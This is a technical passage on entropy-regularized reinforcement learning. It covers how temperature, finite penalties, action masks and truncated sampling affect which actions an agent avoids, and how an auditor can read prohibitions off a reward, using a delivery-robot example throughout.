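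They also prove that the damage has no general limit when actions are continuous. Their construction inserts an extra state before each possible next state. One range of actions there continues the original task, and another leads to a dead end. By adjusting the lengths of these ranges and the reward at the dead end, they can make the soft-optimal policy follow any distribution they choose at the preceding state, while the hard-optimal policy stays the same. Applying this at every state lowers the soft-optimal policy's value to that of the worst policy in the original task. The result is consistent with the limit of γτ log|A|/(1 − γ), because a continuous range can be arbitrarily long, so its entropy has no upper bound. The proof shows that such traps can exist but doesn't establish how common they are.

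Zhang and colleagues looked for similar effects in six simulated control tasks, with five training runs of each algorithm per task and a temperature of 0.2. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a jointed arm, getting round a wall and hopping. Soft actor-critic learned to fly the drone with simplified physics, but with realistic physics it always failed, while PPO could succeed.

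The two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so these scores alone don't identify the cause. Two further checks by Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. First, they trained a second set of values, without entropy, on the experience soft actor-critic had collected. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, these values favoured steering back and braking, as PPO did, whereas the soft values favoured an action that took the vehicle further off course. Second, they modified soft actor-critic to use the values without entropy wherever the two sets disagreed strongly, which mostly corrected its behaviour in both the vehicle and drone tasks. Tuning a single temperature for all states helped in some of the three harder tasks but never beat PPO.

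The same inflated values explain some of the successes. In the hopping task, soft actor-critic leaned the robot forward even though its current reward estimates favoured a more stable pose, and this risky move led to higher rewards. PPO got stuck in front of the wall, where it earned an immediate reward for approaching the goal. Entropy can therefore lead an agent away from an action that only appears best, as well as from one that is best.

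### Entropy over a large vocabulary

Language models choose among far more actions than most robots. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harmful effect of entropy bonuses in language models that does not depend on including future entropy in the values, since the bonus was added only to the training objective for each token. There are about 150,000 possible tokens, nearly all of them unsuitable at any given point, so a bonus for spreading probability evenly moves some probability to tokens that spoil the reply. The risk grows with the length of the reply. If such tokens together get a probability of one in a thousand at every step, a reply of 512 tokens avoids them all 60% of the time, and one of 4,096 tokens less than 2% of the time.

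Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and a number puzzle called Countdown, with different limits on the length of its replies. On Countdown with a limit of 32 tokens, entropy weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy, but a weight of 0.01 reduced it by 30 percentage points. With 512 tokens, the largest weight reduced accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12% to almost zero, and even the smallest weight no longer helped. On the mathematics problems, mild weights helped at 512 tokens, but every weight did harm at 4,096 tokens or more. This pattern fits the explanation that small errors accumulate, though longer replies also change other aspects of training. Huang and colleagues propose rewarding entropy only among tokens to which the model already gives relatively high probability, and this outperformed the ordinary bonus in their tests.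 *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) likewise finds that limiting the bonus to a smaller set of tokens reduces the bias when good tokens are rare.

The order of the tokens can also change. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the probabilities of a reply's first token before and after training with an ordinary entropy bonus. Before training, sensible tokens held almost all the probability. Afterwards, the distribution was nearly even, and many meaningless tokens were among the most probable. An exact softmax over fixed values would have flattened the probabilities without reordering them. But once the probabilities are almost equal, small training errors can put a meaningless token first.

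## What finite penalties can and cannot secure

Designers often try to prevent an outcome by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever it occurs. A finite penalty can rule out the outcome if the agent maximizes reward alone, but can only make it rarer if the objective also includes entropy.

Suppose the path across the flower bed is now a shortcut worth 12 to the delivery robot, while the road is still worth 10 and the detour 9. The designer subtracts a penalty for each crossing.

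| Penalty | Hard-optimal: crosses | Soft-optimal, τ = 1: crosses | Soft-optimal, τ = 10: crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 84.4% | 39.1% |
| 3 | 0% | 21.2% | 32.2% |
| 7 | 0% | 0.49% | 24.2% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.00006% | 11.5% |

Any penalty above 2 makes the shortcut worse than the road, so the hard-optimal robot never crosses. At temperature 1 and a penalty of 16, the soft-optimal robot still crosses about once in 1.6 million trips. At temperature 10, the same penalty has much less effect.

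### Exact penalties without entropy

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is also enough in longer tasks if the objective has no entropy term. The designer names a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Checking only the last step before failure is not enough, because a car heading for a wall may become unable to stop long before it hits. The proof therefore uses the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy avoids failure forever. From any state outside the kernel, failure is inevitable. A policy is safe if it never leaves the kernel after starting inside it.

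The constrained problem is to earn the most reward using safe policies only. In the penalized problem, the agent may follow any policy but loses p when it fails. Suppose that failure always arrives within T steps once it has become unavoidable. Then there is a finite threshold p∗ such that, for every larger penalty, all solutions of the penalized problem also solve the constrained one. A sufficient value is

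p∗ = γ^(−T) [ r_U (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ]

Here r_U is the highest reward outside the kernel, r_out is the highest reward for any action taken outside the kernel or leading out of it, r_in is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside, and V_min is the lowest value of any state inside. The bracketed term is an upper bound on what the agent could gain by leaving. The factor γ^(−T) compensates for discounting, since the penalty may arrive T steps late. With a discount factor of 0.9, γ^(−T) is 2.9 for a delay of ten steps and 194 for a delay of fifty.

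The required penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. Massiani, Heim and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range, using a discount factor of 0.6. Any positive penalty was enough when the satellite earned a reward of 1 only at the desired equilibrium, but the penalty had to be 111 when it earned that reward for being near the right distance at any speed.

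The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and exact values. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still suffices when a neural network approximates the values.

### The same penalties with entropy

Adding entropy to the objective removes the threshold. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies finite, deterministic tasks and focuses on critical actions, which take the agent from inside the viability kernel to outside it. A safe policy gives every critical action probability zero, while a δ-safe policy gives each one a probability of at most δ. If a state has k critical actions, their total probability under a δ-safe policy is therefore at most kδ.

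The penalized objective is

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t,a_t) + τ H(π(·|s_t)) − p c(s_t,a_t) ) ]

where c is zero for actions that stay in the kernel and becomes positive somewhere on every path to failure. A finite p leaves every soft value finite, so the soft-optimal policy gives critical actions some probability and is never safe in the strict sense. But for any δ above zero and any temperature, there is a finite penalty beyond which the policy is δ-safe. A large enough penalty also brings the probabilities of all the other actions as close as the designer likes to those of the constrained soft-optimal policy, which maximizes reward plus entropy using safe policies alone.

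The proof compares the two kinds of action. An action that stays in the kernel has a soft value of at least some number v, because the agent could follow a deterministic safe policy from then on, which incurs no penalty and earns no entropy. The soft value of a critical action is at most u + τh − pw. In this expression, u limits the future reward, h limits the future entropy, and w is the least discounted cost that the agent can incur after taking the action. Substituting both limits into the softmax formula gives

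π(a|s) ≤ exp( (u − v + τh − pw)/τ )

for every critical action. The right-hand side is below δ if

p > [ u − v + τ ( h + log(1/δ) ) ] / w

The sufficient penalty therefore grows linearly with the temperature and, like the gap needed for a probability bound, with log(1/δ). If failure can occur T steps after the action and only the failure is penalized, w can be as small as γ^T, and the sufficient penalty then grows exponentially with the delay.

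A large enough finite penalty ensures that the policy's mode, its most probable action, is never a critical action, even though the policy still gives critical actions some probability. The most probable of |A| actions always has a probability of at least 1/|A|, so no critical action can be the mode once δ is below 1/|A|.

### The cliff grid

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues illustrate these results on a small grid with a cliff in the middle of its bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, moves in one of four directions and loses 1 per step until it reaches the right-hand column. Stepping off the cliff incurs the penalty p and traps the agent there, where it still collects entropy bonuses. The discount factor is 0.95.

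For this grid, u can be 0, v can be −20 and w is 1. The limit on future entropy derived earlier, γ log|A|/(1 − γ), gives h = 26.3. The published proof uses a looser limit. At temperature 1, a penalty of about 60 is enough to keep the probability of stepping off the cliff below one in a million at each step. At temperature 10, a penalty of about 422 is enough. If only the mode must be safe, penalties of about 48 and 297 are enough at these two temperatures.

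In the experiments, the smallest penalty that made the mode safe rose with the temperature, and a high enough temperature made any fixed penalty too small, because the penalty became negligible next to the entropy bonus. Every state offers four actions and the bonuses never stop, so as the temperature rises the policy approaches choosing all four with equal probability in every state, and an agent next to the cliff steps off it about a quarter of the time.

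This effect depends on what happens after a failure. If falling ended the episode, the agent would also lose all its future bonuses, and that loss grows in proportion to the temperature. An agent next to the cliff has three safe actions, so a safe policy can collect at least τ log 3 per step forever, which adds up to about 22τ. At very high temperatures, the agent would therefore step off less than once in a billion decisions, even without a penalty. It would avoid the cliff because of the same preference for longer episodes that kept some agents from finishing their tasks.

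### How entropy makes the mode more cautious

Entropy can also improve safety when a constraint actually removes the dangerous actions, as a fence around the cliff does. An agent next to the fence has three actions left, which limits its entropy there to log 3, or 1.10, compared with log 4, or 1.39, elsewhere. A soft-optimal agent therefore prefers to stay away from the edge and is less likely to enter states that often lead there. In the fenced grid, higher temperatures moved the mode further from the cliff and made its route to the target longer. When Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues removed the reward and left only entropy, an agent starting on the left headed for the top-left corner instead of the target.

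Staying away from the edge leaves a margin for disturbances. To measure this, they trained soft actor-critic on two simulated tasks at fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1, with 25 training runs per temperature. In the first task, a pendulum starts upright and earns more reward the closer it leans to 40 degrees, an angle at which its motor is too weak to hold it. Falling past 90 degrees incurs a penalty of 90 and ends the episode. In the second, Hopper, a one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. A fall ends the episode with a penalty of 500, although the paper's list of settings gives 300.

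After training without noise, they took the mode of each policy, added random noise to its actions, and tested it for 100 episodes at each noise level. The table gives the average share of episodes without a failure. Pendulum actions range from −2 to 2 and Hopper actions from −1 to 1.

| Task and largest noise | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1 | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
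| Pendulum, 2 | 0% | 42% | 66% | 61% |
| Hopper, none | 93% | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Hopper, 0.5 | 31% | 54% | 95% | 83% |
| Hopper, 1 | 0% | 14% | 34% | 48% |

Higher temperatures made the mode much better at withstanding noise, although the trend is less regular for Hopper, whose results varied widely between training runs. The caution also reduced the reward. The pendulum leaned less, and Hopper moved more slowly. In some runs at high temperatures, Hopper learned to stand still, which counts as a success in the table.

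These results measure how the mode performs under outside disturbances, not how often the randomized policies themselves would fail. Because the figures are rounded, an entry of 100% could also include a failure rate of nearly half a percent. The proof shows that raising the temperature never lowers the total entropy of the constrained soft-optimal policy, but the evidence that more entropy leads to fewer failures is experimental. The fixed penalties may have worked across all temperatures partly because a failure ended the episode. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues note that this acts as an additional penalty that grows with the temperature.

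### Limits on expected cost

A designer who does not know how large a penalty to set can instead limit the expected cost and let an algorithm find the penalty. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes its objective while keeping the expected discounted cost at or below a limit d. The algorithm penalizes each unit of cost by λ, the Lagrange multiplier.

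*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) analyses this problem with an entropy bonus. For a given λ, the agent maximises an ordinary soft objective with reward r − λc. Its optimal policy is therefore a softmax policy with a finite penalty, which gives every action positive probability. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) derives the same exponential form for a constraint applied to each state separately.

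The multiplier is finite whenever some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. If such a policy keeps its cost at least ξ below the limit, Ying and colleagues show that

λ ≤ ( V_best − V_spare ) / ξ

where V_best is the highest soft value attainable within the limit and V_spare is the soft value of the policy with room to spare.

In the robot's original problem, the flower bed is worth 5, and at temperature 1 the robot crosses it on 0.49% of trips. Suppose each crossing costs 1 and the designer limits the expected cost to one in a thousand. A policy that never crosses has a slack of 0.001, and the formula gives an upper limit of 2.59 on the multiplier. The actual multiplier is 1.59, which lowers the value of the flower bed to 3.41. The robot then crosses on exactly one trip in a thousand, the most the limit allows. A limit of one in a million raises the multiplier to 8.50. If the limit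 is zero, no policy has any slack, because costs cannot be negative, and the multiplier grows without bound.

For hard-optimal agents, by contrast, penalties can enforce a limit of zero exactly but do not reliably enforce limits above zero. Massiani, Heim and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is and earn nothing, or leave, earn a reward and then fail. With their discount factor of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the agent should leave 10% of the time. It always leaves if the penalty is below 10 and always stays if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions tie and every mixture is optimal, including those that break the limit. An entropy bonus removes this ambiguity, because each penalty then has only one optimal policy.

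### Removing or masking an action

With a Shannon entropy bonus, no finite penalty can reduce an action's probability to exactly zero. To get zero, the designer can replace Shannon entropy with a sparse regularizer, or keep the entropy bonus and remove the action.

Most software rules out actions with a mask on the logits, the scores that the network's softmax turns into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual method, which replaces the logit of each unwanted action with a large negative number such as −10⁸. The exact probability is still positive, but so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The paper also proves that training with a mask still follows a correct gradient for the masked policy.

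One experiment tested masks in a simple strategy game where the agent harvests resources. At any moment, most of the agent's possible actions are invalid. On the largest map, a 24 × 24 grid, only about two of the 576 positions hold a unit that the agent can command. With a mask on the choice of units, agents earned an average return of 40 on maps of every size. Without a mask, agents penalized 0.01 for each invalid action matched this on the smallest map, but none of the penalties tested raised the average return above 1 on the larger maps. The penalized agents there usually learned to avoid invalid choices, but not to harvest.

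The mask must stay on after training, because a masked action gets no gradient and the network never learns to avoid it. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, the agents' average return on the largest map fell from 40 to 17, and they picked an invalid unit about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) observes that training with a mask suppresses valid actions with poor results more than invalid ones.

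If a mask is added only after training, the soft values still include the rewards and entropy that the agent expected from the masked action, so it may head for a state that was valuable mainly because of that action. If the mask is also applied throughout training, the agent solves the constrained problem and has the same reason as in the fenced grid to avoid states with few safe actions.

Masking guarantees zero probability only for the actions on the list of blocked actions, and making that list can be hard. The designer has to include every action that leaves the viability kernel, which requires a good model of the environment.

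A reference policy can rule out an action without a mask by giving it zero probability, as described earlier. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derives the same result for a reference distribution over states and actions. A language model with finite logits gives every token a positive probability, so using it as the reference policy rules out no token.

### A reward of minus infinity

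*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proposes giving the agent a damage signal separate from the reward, so that it can learn which actions are unsafe regardless of how much reward they bring. The follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), lets the designer set a damage budget, such as three units per episode, that the agent must never exceed. A term added to the value is zero if the agent is certain to stay within the budget, and minus infinity if there is any chance of exceeding it.

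Such a rule can depend on what has already happened. An agent with a budget of three may take a rewarding but damaging action three times and then never again. For each state and action, let k∗(s,a) be the smallest remaining budget that makes the action safe. It satisfies

k∗(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [ D(s,a,s′) + min_b k∗(s′,b) ]

where D is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero and applying this equation repeatedly gives the right budgets. The feasible policies are exactly those that give probability zero to every action whose k∗ exceeds the remaining budget.

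An action worth minus infinity has zero probability at every temperature. A state's soft value, like its ordinary value, is minus infinity only if all its actions are worth minus infinity. Both Bellman equations therefore assign minus infinity to the same earlier actions.

The equation takes into account which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, so a one-in-a-billion chance of damage counts as much as certain damage. Suppose the delivery robot has a zero budget and a tiny chance of skidding into the flower bed from either the road or the detour. The road, the detour and the route straight across the flowers are then all worth minus infinity, and the softmax formula no longer defines a policy. A finite penalty or a limit on expected cost would still distinguish the road from the route across the flowers.

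### Deploying the mode

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues note that developers often deploy the mode of a policy after training. The mode gives probability zero to every action except the most probable one, and in their setting it is safe if the penalty is large enough. It also avoids the problem of duplicate actions within a single decision. If the software lists 20 lines across the flower bed, each worth 5, a robot that follows the mode still takes the road.

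The harmless detour also gets zero probability, though, and the most probable action may not be the right one, because future entropy can change the ranking. The guarantee also requires the policy to be close to the exact soft optimum, and trained language models may not be. In tests by Angell and colleagues, greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, still produced some harmful replies.

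When the designer wants a risk limit above zero, the mode can exceed that limit even if the randomized policy does not. In the stay-or-leave example, a limit of 0.06 would allow the agent to leave 60% of the time. The mode of that policy always leaves, which gives a risk of 0.1.

### Truncating the distribution

Language model software often drops the least probable tokens before sampling and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. One method drops every token below a fixed probability, and another keeps only the k most probable tokens. A third, nucleus sampling, adds tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%. All three give the dropped tokens a probability of exactly zero while keeping some randomness.

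Which actions get a zero depends on the temperature and on the other options. When the flower bed is worth 5, the delivery robot crosses it on the following share of trips.

| Rule | One line, τ = 1 | One line, τ = 2 | 20 lines, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Drop actions below 1% | 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Mode | 0% | 0% | 0% |

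With 20 lines across the flower bed, the road and the detour make up 91% of the distribution, so nucleus sampling keeps nine of the lines to reach 95% and drops the other eleven, which are exactly as good. Keeping only the two most probable routes excludes every line in all three cases, but if the detour closes, a line becomes the second most probable route and is kept.

Truncation can also remove rare but valuable actions, because it depends only on probabilities. In a language model, it excludes a reply only if some token in the reply falls below the cut-off. A harmful reply whose tokens all pass the cut-off remains possible, even if the reply as a whole is very improbable.

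### Other routes to the same outcome

Blocking an action does not block the outcome if the agent has another way to reach it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, explains that if the designer penalizes everything in some category, the next best option may be the most similar thing that escapes the penalty. The post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that this substitute may be just as dangerous.

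Suppose the robot can take the road, the detour, a shortcut worth 12 across the front flower bed, or a shortcut worth 11.5 across the back one. A hard-optimal robot always crosses the front bed, and if the designer masks that route, it always crosses the back bed. At temperature 1, a soft-optimal robot crosses one of the beds on 89.7% of trips. With the front route masked, it crosses the back bed on 76.6%. Softmax divides the freed probability among the remaining actions in proportion to their existing probabilities, so most of it goes to the back shortcut.

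Penalizing damage to flowers anywhere would cover both routes, provided the robot's sensors detect the damage. A mask could also cover both if it blocked every action that leads to a trampled bed, but the designer would first have to know about the back bed.

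## Reading constraints off a reward when there is a temperature

An auditor who wants to know what an existing reward rules out has to reverse the process of a designer, who starts from an unwanted action and sets a penalty for it. Besides the reward, the auditor needs the transition probabilities and the discount factor, because every value depends on them.

### Two ways to make the list

If the agent maximizes reward exactly, the auditor can list its forbidden actions in three steps.

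1. Solve the Bellman equations for Q∗ and V∗ in every state.
2. Subtract Q∗(s,a) from V∗(s) to get the gap of every action in every state.
3. List every pair of state and action with a gap above zero.

If the agent is soft-optimal, the auditor needs five.

1. Choose a temperature τ and a probability bound ε.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation. If the task has a fixed length, start at the last step, where Q_soft is just the reward, and work backwards. Otherwise, start from any guess and apply the equation until the values settle.
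3. Compute log π(a|s) = ( Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s) ) / τ for every action in every state.
4. List every pair of state and action for which this is below log ε.
5. Compute the chance that the agent takes each act of interest at least once in an episode.

The third step uses logarithms because a computer rounds a probability such as exp(−1,000) to zero but can store the number −1,000. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the backward calculation for tasks whose rewards can change from step to step. Each entry on the list then needs a time as well as a state and an action.

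For the delivery robot with routes worth 10, 9 and 5, the hard list always contains the detour and the flower bed. The soft list depends on the two numbers chosen at the start.

| Temperature τ | Soft list for ε = 1% | Soft list for ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | detour, flower bed | flower bed |
| 0.5 | flower bed | flower bed |
| 1 | flower bed | nothing |
| 2 | nothing | nothing |

In the middle rows, the soft list separates the flower bed from the harmless detour. It is also graded, so the auditor can see how far each action is from the bound. At temperature 1, the log-probabilities are −0.32 for the road, −1.32 for the detour and −5.32 for the flower bed.

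The fifth step matters because the first four apply to one state at a time. Suppose a robot can take the road, worth 10, or go to a loading dock for no immediate reward. At the dock, it can take a ramp, worth 5, or drive off the edge, worth 2. At temperature 1, it goes to the dock on 0.70% of trips and drives off the edge on 4.7% of those visits. With a bound of 1%, the soft list contains going to the dock but not driving off the edge. Yet the chance of driving off the edge over a whole trip is 0.033%, or about one in 3,000. Repeated decisions have the opposite effect, since an action that is unlikely at each decision is more likely to happen at least once during the trip.

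For a task of T steps, the auditor can compute these chances backwards. Let c(s,a) be 1 for the act in question and 0 otherwise, and let h_t(s) be the chance that the agent takes it at step t or later. Then h_T = 0 and

h_t(s) = Σ_a π_t(a|s) [ c(s,a) + (1 − c(s,a)) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) h_{t+1}(s′) ]

If the task never ends, the auditor also has to choose a time period, because an agent that keeps returning to a state will eventually take every action there.

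### Two numbers the reward does not contain

The auditor can look up τ for an agent trained with a fixed entropy bonus, since it is a training setting, but for a person modeled as Boltzmann-rational it is an estimate. The bound ε depends on how much risk the auditor accepts, and the reward is little help in choosing it. Measured by lost reward, detours are a bigger problem than crossing the flower bed. At temperature 1, the robot loses an average of 0.27 per trip by taking the detour (a gap of 1 on 26.8% of trips) and only 0.025 by crossing the flower bed (a gap of 5 on 0.49% of trips).

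Under softmax, the average loss from an action in a single decision is at most Δ exp(−Δ/τ), which is largest when the gap Δ equals the temperature τ and becomes tiny for very bad actions. An auditor who still worries more about the flower bed must have a reason that is not in the reward, such as a rule against trampling flowers.

A fixed ε also works badly when there are many actions. In the stop-or-enter task, suppose stopping gives a reward of 1 and entering leads to a room with 1,000 actions that each give 0. At a temperature of 1, the agent stops only 0.27% of the time and, once inside the room, takes each action with probability 0.1%. The soft list for a bound of 1% therefore contains stopping and all 1,000 actions in the room. It leaves out only entering, which is the only action on the hard list. The auditor can remove the 1,000 equally good actions by comparing each action with the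 most probable one in its state. Stopping would still be on the list, because its low probability comes from the entropy available in the room.

### Many optimal policies or one

The hard list contains an action only if every hard-optimal policy avoids it. An auditor who trains one agent and notes which actions it never takes may therefore find too many prohibitions, since the agent may never choose an action that ties for best. The gaps are the same whichever hard-optimal policy the agent learns, because all such policies share the same Q∗.

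At any temperature above zero, the soft-optimal policy is unique, because the soft Bellman equation has a single solution and each state has a single best mixture of actions. The auditor can therefore read the probabilities off that policy without checking others. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the same policy is best for every starting distribution, and that this also holds when a penalty for leaving a reference policy replaces the entropy bonus.

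Shehab and colleagues note that the policy is unique only in accessible states. For a hard-optimal agent judged from its starting point, the policy is also undetermined in every state the agent chooses to avoid. A soft-optimal agent occasionally visits such states, so its choices there affect its score, and its policy is undetermined only in states that no sequence of actions can reach.

An audit's conclusion also has to include a temperature and a probability. For a hard-optimal policy, the conclusion can be "this reward forbids the flower bed", which depends only on the reward and the environment. For a soft-optimal policy, it becomes "at temperature 1, this reward keeps the robot from choosing the flower bed more than 1% of the time", and raising the temperature can push the rate above 1% even if the reward stays the same. The reward also doesn't determine which kind of conclusion applies,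 since Pitis treats the choice between the hard and soft equations as a separate design decision.

### Different rewards with the same list

Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the hard list, but it affects a soft-optimal agent in the same way as dividing the temperature by ten. With values of 100, 90 and 50 at temperature 1, the robot takes the detour on 0.0045% of trips and practically never crosses the flower bed, so both are on the list if the bound is 1%. With values of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, it crosses the flower bed on 24% of trips, and the list is empty. An auditor given the reward in cents and the temperature in dollars will get the soft list badly wrong but the hard list right.

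Some changes to a reward affect neither list. The best known is potential-based shaping, which designers use to give an agent hints about its progress. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and replaces the reward with

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Skalse and colleagues build on a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, which establishes that shaping preserves the hard-optimal policies. The soft case follows from the soft Bellman equation. If we subtract Φ(s) from the soft value of every state and of every action in it, the new values satisfy the equation for the shaped reward:

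E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ( V_soft(s′) − Φ(s′) ) ] = Q_soft(s,a) − Φ(s)

The probabilities depend only on the difference between Q_soft and V_soft, which stays the same. The same calculation applies to the hard list, with a maximum in place of the soft value.

Shaping can make a reward misleading. In the loading-dock example, let Φ be 3 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting. The reward for going to the dock rises from 0 to 3, the reward for taking the ramp falls from 5 to 2, and the reward for driving off the edge falls from 2 to −1. The robot behaves exactly as before, even though the new rewards seem to encourage trips to the dock and punish driving off the edge. Both lists depend on comparisons between whole courses of action, so the auditor can't tell from the sign of a single reward whether it represents a prohibition.

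Skalse and colleagues describe another harmless change, S′-redistribution, which alters how an action's reward varies with the next state but keeps the average the same. For example, a road whose reward is always 10 gives the same lists as one whose reward is 20 when dry and 0 when flooded, if dry and flooded are equally likely. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value, so a penalty of 1,000 on such a transition does not forbid any action.

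According to Skalse and Abate, shaping and redistribution are the only changes that preserve the soft-optimal policy at a given temperature, and the same is true for Boltzmann choice over ordinary values. The hard list also stays the same under any other change that preserves the set of best actions in each state. Two rewards can therefore have the same hard list and very different soft ones. If someone swaps the values of the detour and the flower bed, the hard-optimal robot still always takes the road, but at temperature 1 the soft-optimal robot now crosses the flower bed on 26.8% of trips. Checking that a new reward has the same optimal policy as the intended one would not reveal this change.

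Shehab and colleagues give the rewards behind a soft-optimal policy in closed form. With the temperature written in, they are

r_t(s,a) = τ log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ ν_{t+1}(s′) ]

where ν_t(s) can be any number for each state and time, except that it is zero after the last step. Those numbers turn out to be the soft values. A task with ten steps, 100 states and four actions has 4,000 rewards, and 1,000 of these numbers remain free once the policy is known. This freedom also limits anyone who tries to recover a reward from behaviour.

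### Errors in a learned reward

Developers often learn a reward from data, so its values contain errors. If the value of one action is too high by d and the others are correct, the error multiplies that action's odds under the softmax formula, p/(1 − p), by exp(d/τ). The table shows how often the robot crosses the flower bed if the learned reward overrates crossing.

| Overestimate d | Hard-optimal | Soft-optimal, τ = 0.2 | Soft-optimal, τ = 1 |
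|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 in 70 billion | 0.49% |
| 2.3 | 0% | 1 in 730,000 | 4.7% |
| 4.9 | 0% | 37.6% | 39.8% |
| 5.1 | 100% | 62.1% | 44.7% |
| 10 | 100% | nearly 100% | 99.1% |

The hard-optimal robot is unaffected until the error reaches the gap of 5, and then its behaviour reverses completely. The soft-optimal robot responds to every error, but gradually. A lower temperature makes crossings rarer to begin with but more sensitive to errors. An overestimate of 2.3 multiplies the odds of a crossing by 10 at temperature 1 and by about 100,000 at temperature 0.2.

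If every soft value could be wrong by up to d in either direction, an action's probability could be up to exp(2d/τ) times higher than the auditor calculated. Small errors in the reward can add up to large errors in these values. If each step's reward is off by at most 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, the soft values can be off by 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5. At temperature 1, an action whose probability the auditor bounded at one in a million could then have a true probability as high as 2.2%. This worst case requires the errors to favour the action at every step. The hard list has the same weakness. With value errors of up to 5, only learned gaps above 10 are certain to be real. Learned rewards are also likely to be least accurate for actions that rarely appear in the data, which often include seriously harmful ones.

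Jhaveri and colleagues instead show that if two sets of values differ by at most d, the probability of any group of actions differs by at most the square root of d/τ, with a tighter limit for small errors. For an error of 0.01 at temperature 1, the tighter limit is about two percentage points. This is useful for common actions but almost useless for an action with a bound of one in a million. The limit on the ratio is much more informative there, since it allows an increase of only 2%, to 1.02 in a million.

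### Lowering the temperature to zero

The soft and hard lists come from different equations, but the hard list can be recovered from soft-optimal behaviour at low temperatures. Multiplying the log-probability by the temperature gives

τ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the earlier limits on how far soft values can exceed ordinary ones give, with Δ as the ordinary gap,

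−Δ − τ log|A|/(1 − γ) ≤ τ log π(a|s) ≤ −Δ + γτ log|A|/(1 − γ)

As τ goes to zero, both ends approach −Δ, so τ log π(a|s) tends to Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s). An action is on the hard list exactly when this limit is below zero, and the limit's magnitude is the action's gap. In the stop-or-enter task with ten actions in the room, τ log π for entering is −0.24 at temperature 1, −0.77 at 0.1 and −0.98 at 0.01, and its limit is −1. Entering is still the more probable action at temperature 1, so the auditor could not have guessed the hard list from how the probabilities rank.

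Keeping ε fixed and lowering the temperature until the soft list stops changing works in a single decision for any ε below one divided by the number of actions, but it can fail in longer tasks. Suppose a robot picks a district, north or south, and then makes deliveries there forever with a discount factor of 0.9. In the north, both routes are worth 10 per delivery. In the south, one route is worth 10 and the other, across a flower bed, is worth 5. The two districts have the same ordinary value, so neither choice is forbidden.

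At low temperatures, each delivery in the north earns an entropy bonus of τ log 2, and deliveries in the south earn almost none. The discounted bonuses add up to 9τ log 2. The softmax formula divides this by τ, so the odds are 2⁹ to 1, or 512 to 1, in favour of the north.

| Temperature τ | Probability of going south | τ log π | Probability of crossing the flower bed, once south | τ log π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
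| 1 | 0.21% | −6.18 | 0.67% | −5.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.19% | −0.62 | 2 × 10⁻²² | −5.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.19% | −0.06 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ | −5.00 |

With a bound of 1%, the soft list contains going south at every temperature in the table and at every lower one, although going south loses no reward. At temperature 1, going south is even rarer than crossing the flower bed. Lowering the temperature distinguishes the two actions, because the probability of crossing vanishes exponentially while the probability of going south levels off. The inequality above shows that the probability of any optimal action never falls below |A|^(−1/(1 − γ)).

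### Which optimal policy remains

Many policies can be hard-optimal, and the soft-optimal policy converges to one of them as the temperature goes to zero. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, in finite problems, the limit is the one closest to the reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the states the agent visits, with later visits discounted. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the same actions in every state, the limit is the hard-optimal policy with the most discounted entropy.

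The proof compares the soft-optimal policy with hard-optimal ones. At any temperature, the soft-optimal policy earns no more reward than a hard-optimal policy, so it can match or beat that policy on the regularized objective only by staying at least as close to the reference. As the temperature falls, its reward approaches the maximum, and it remains at least as close to the reference as every hard-optimal policy.

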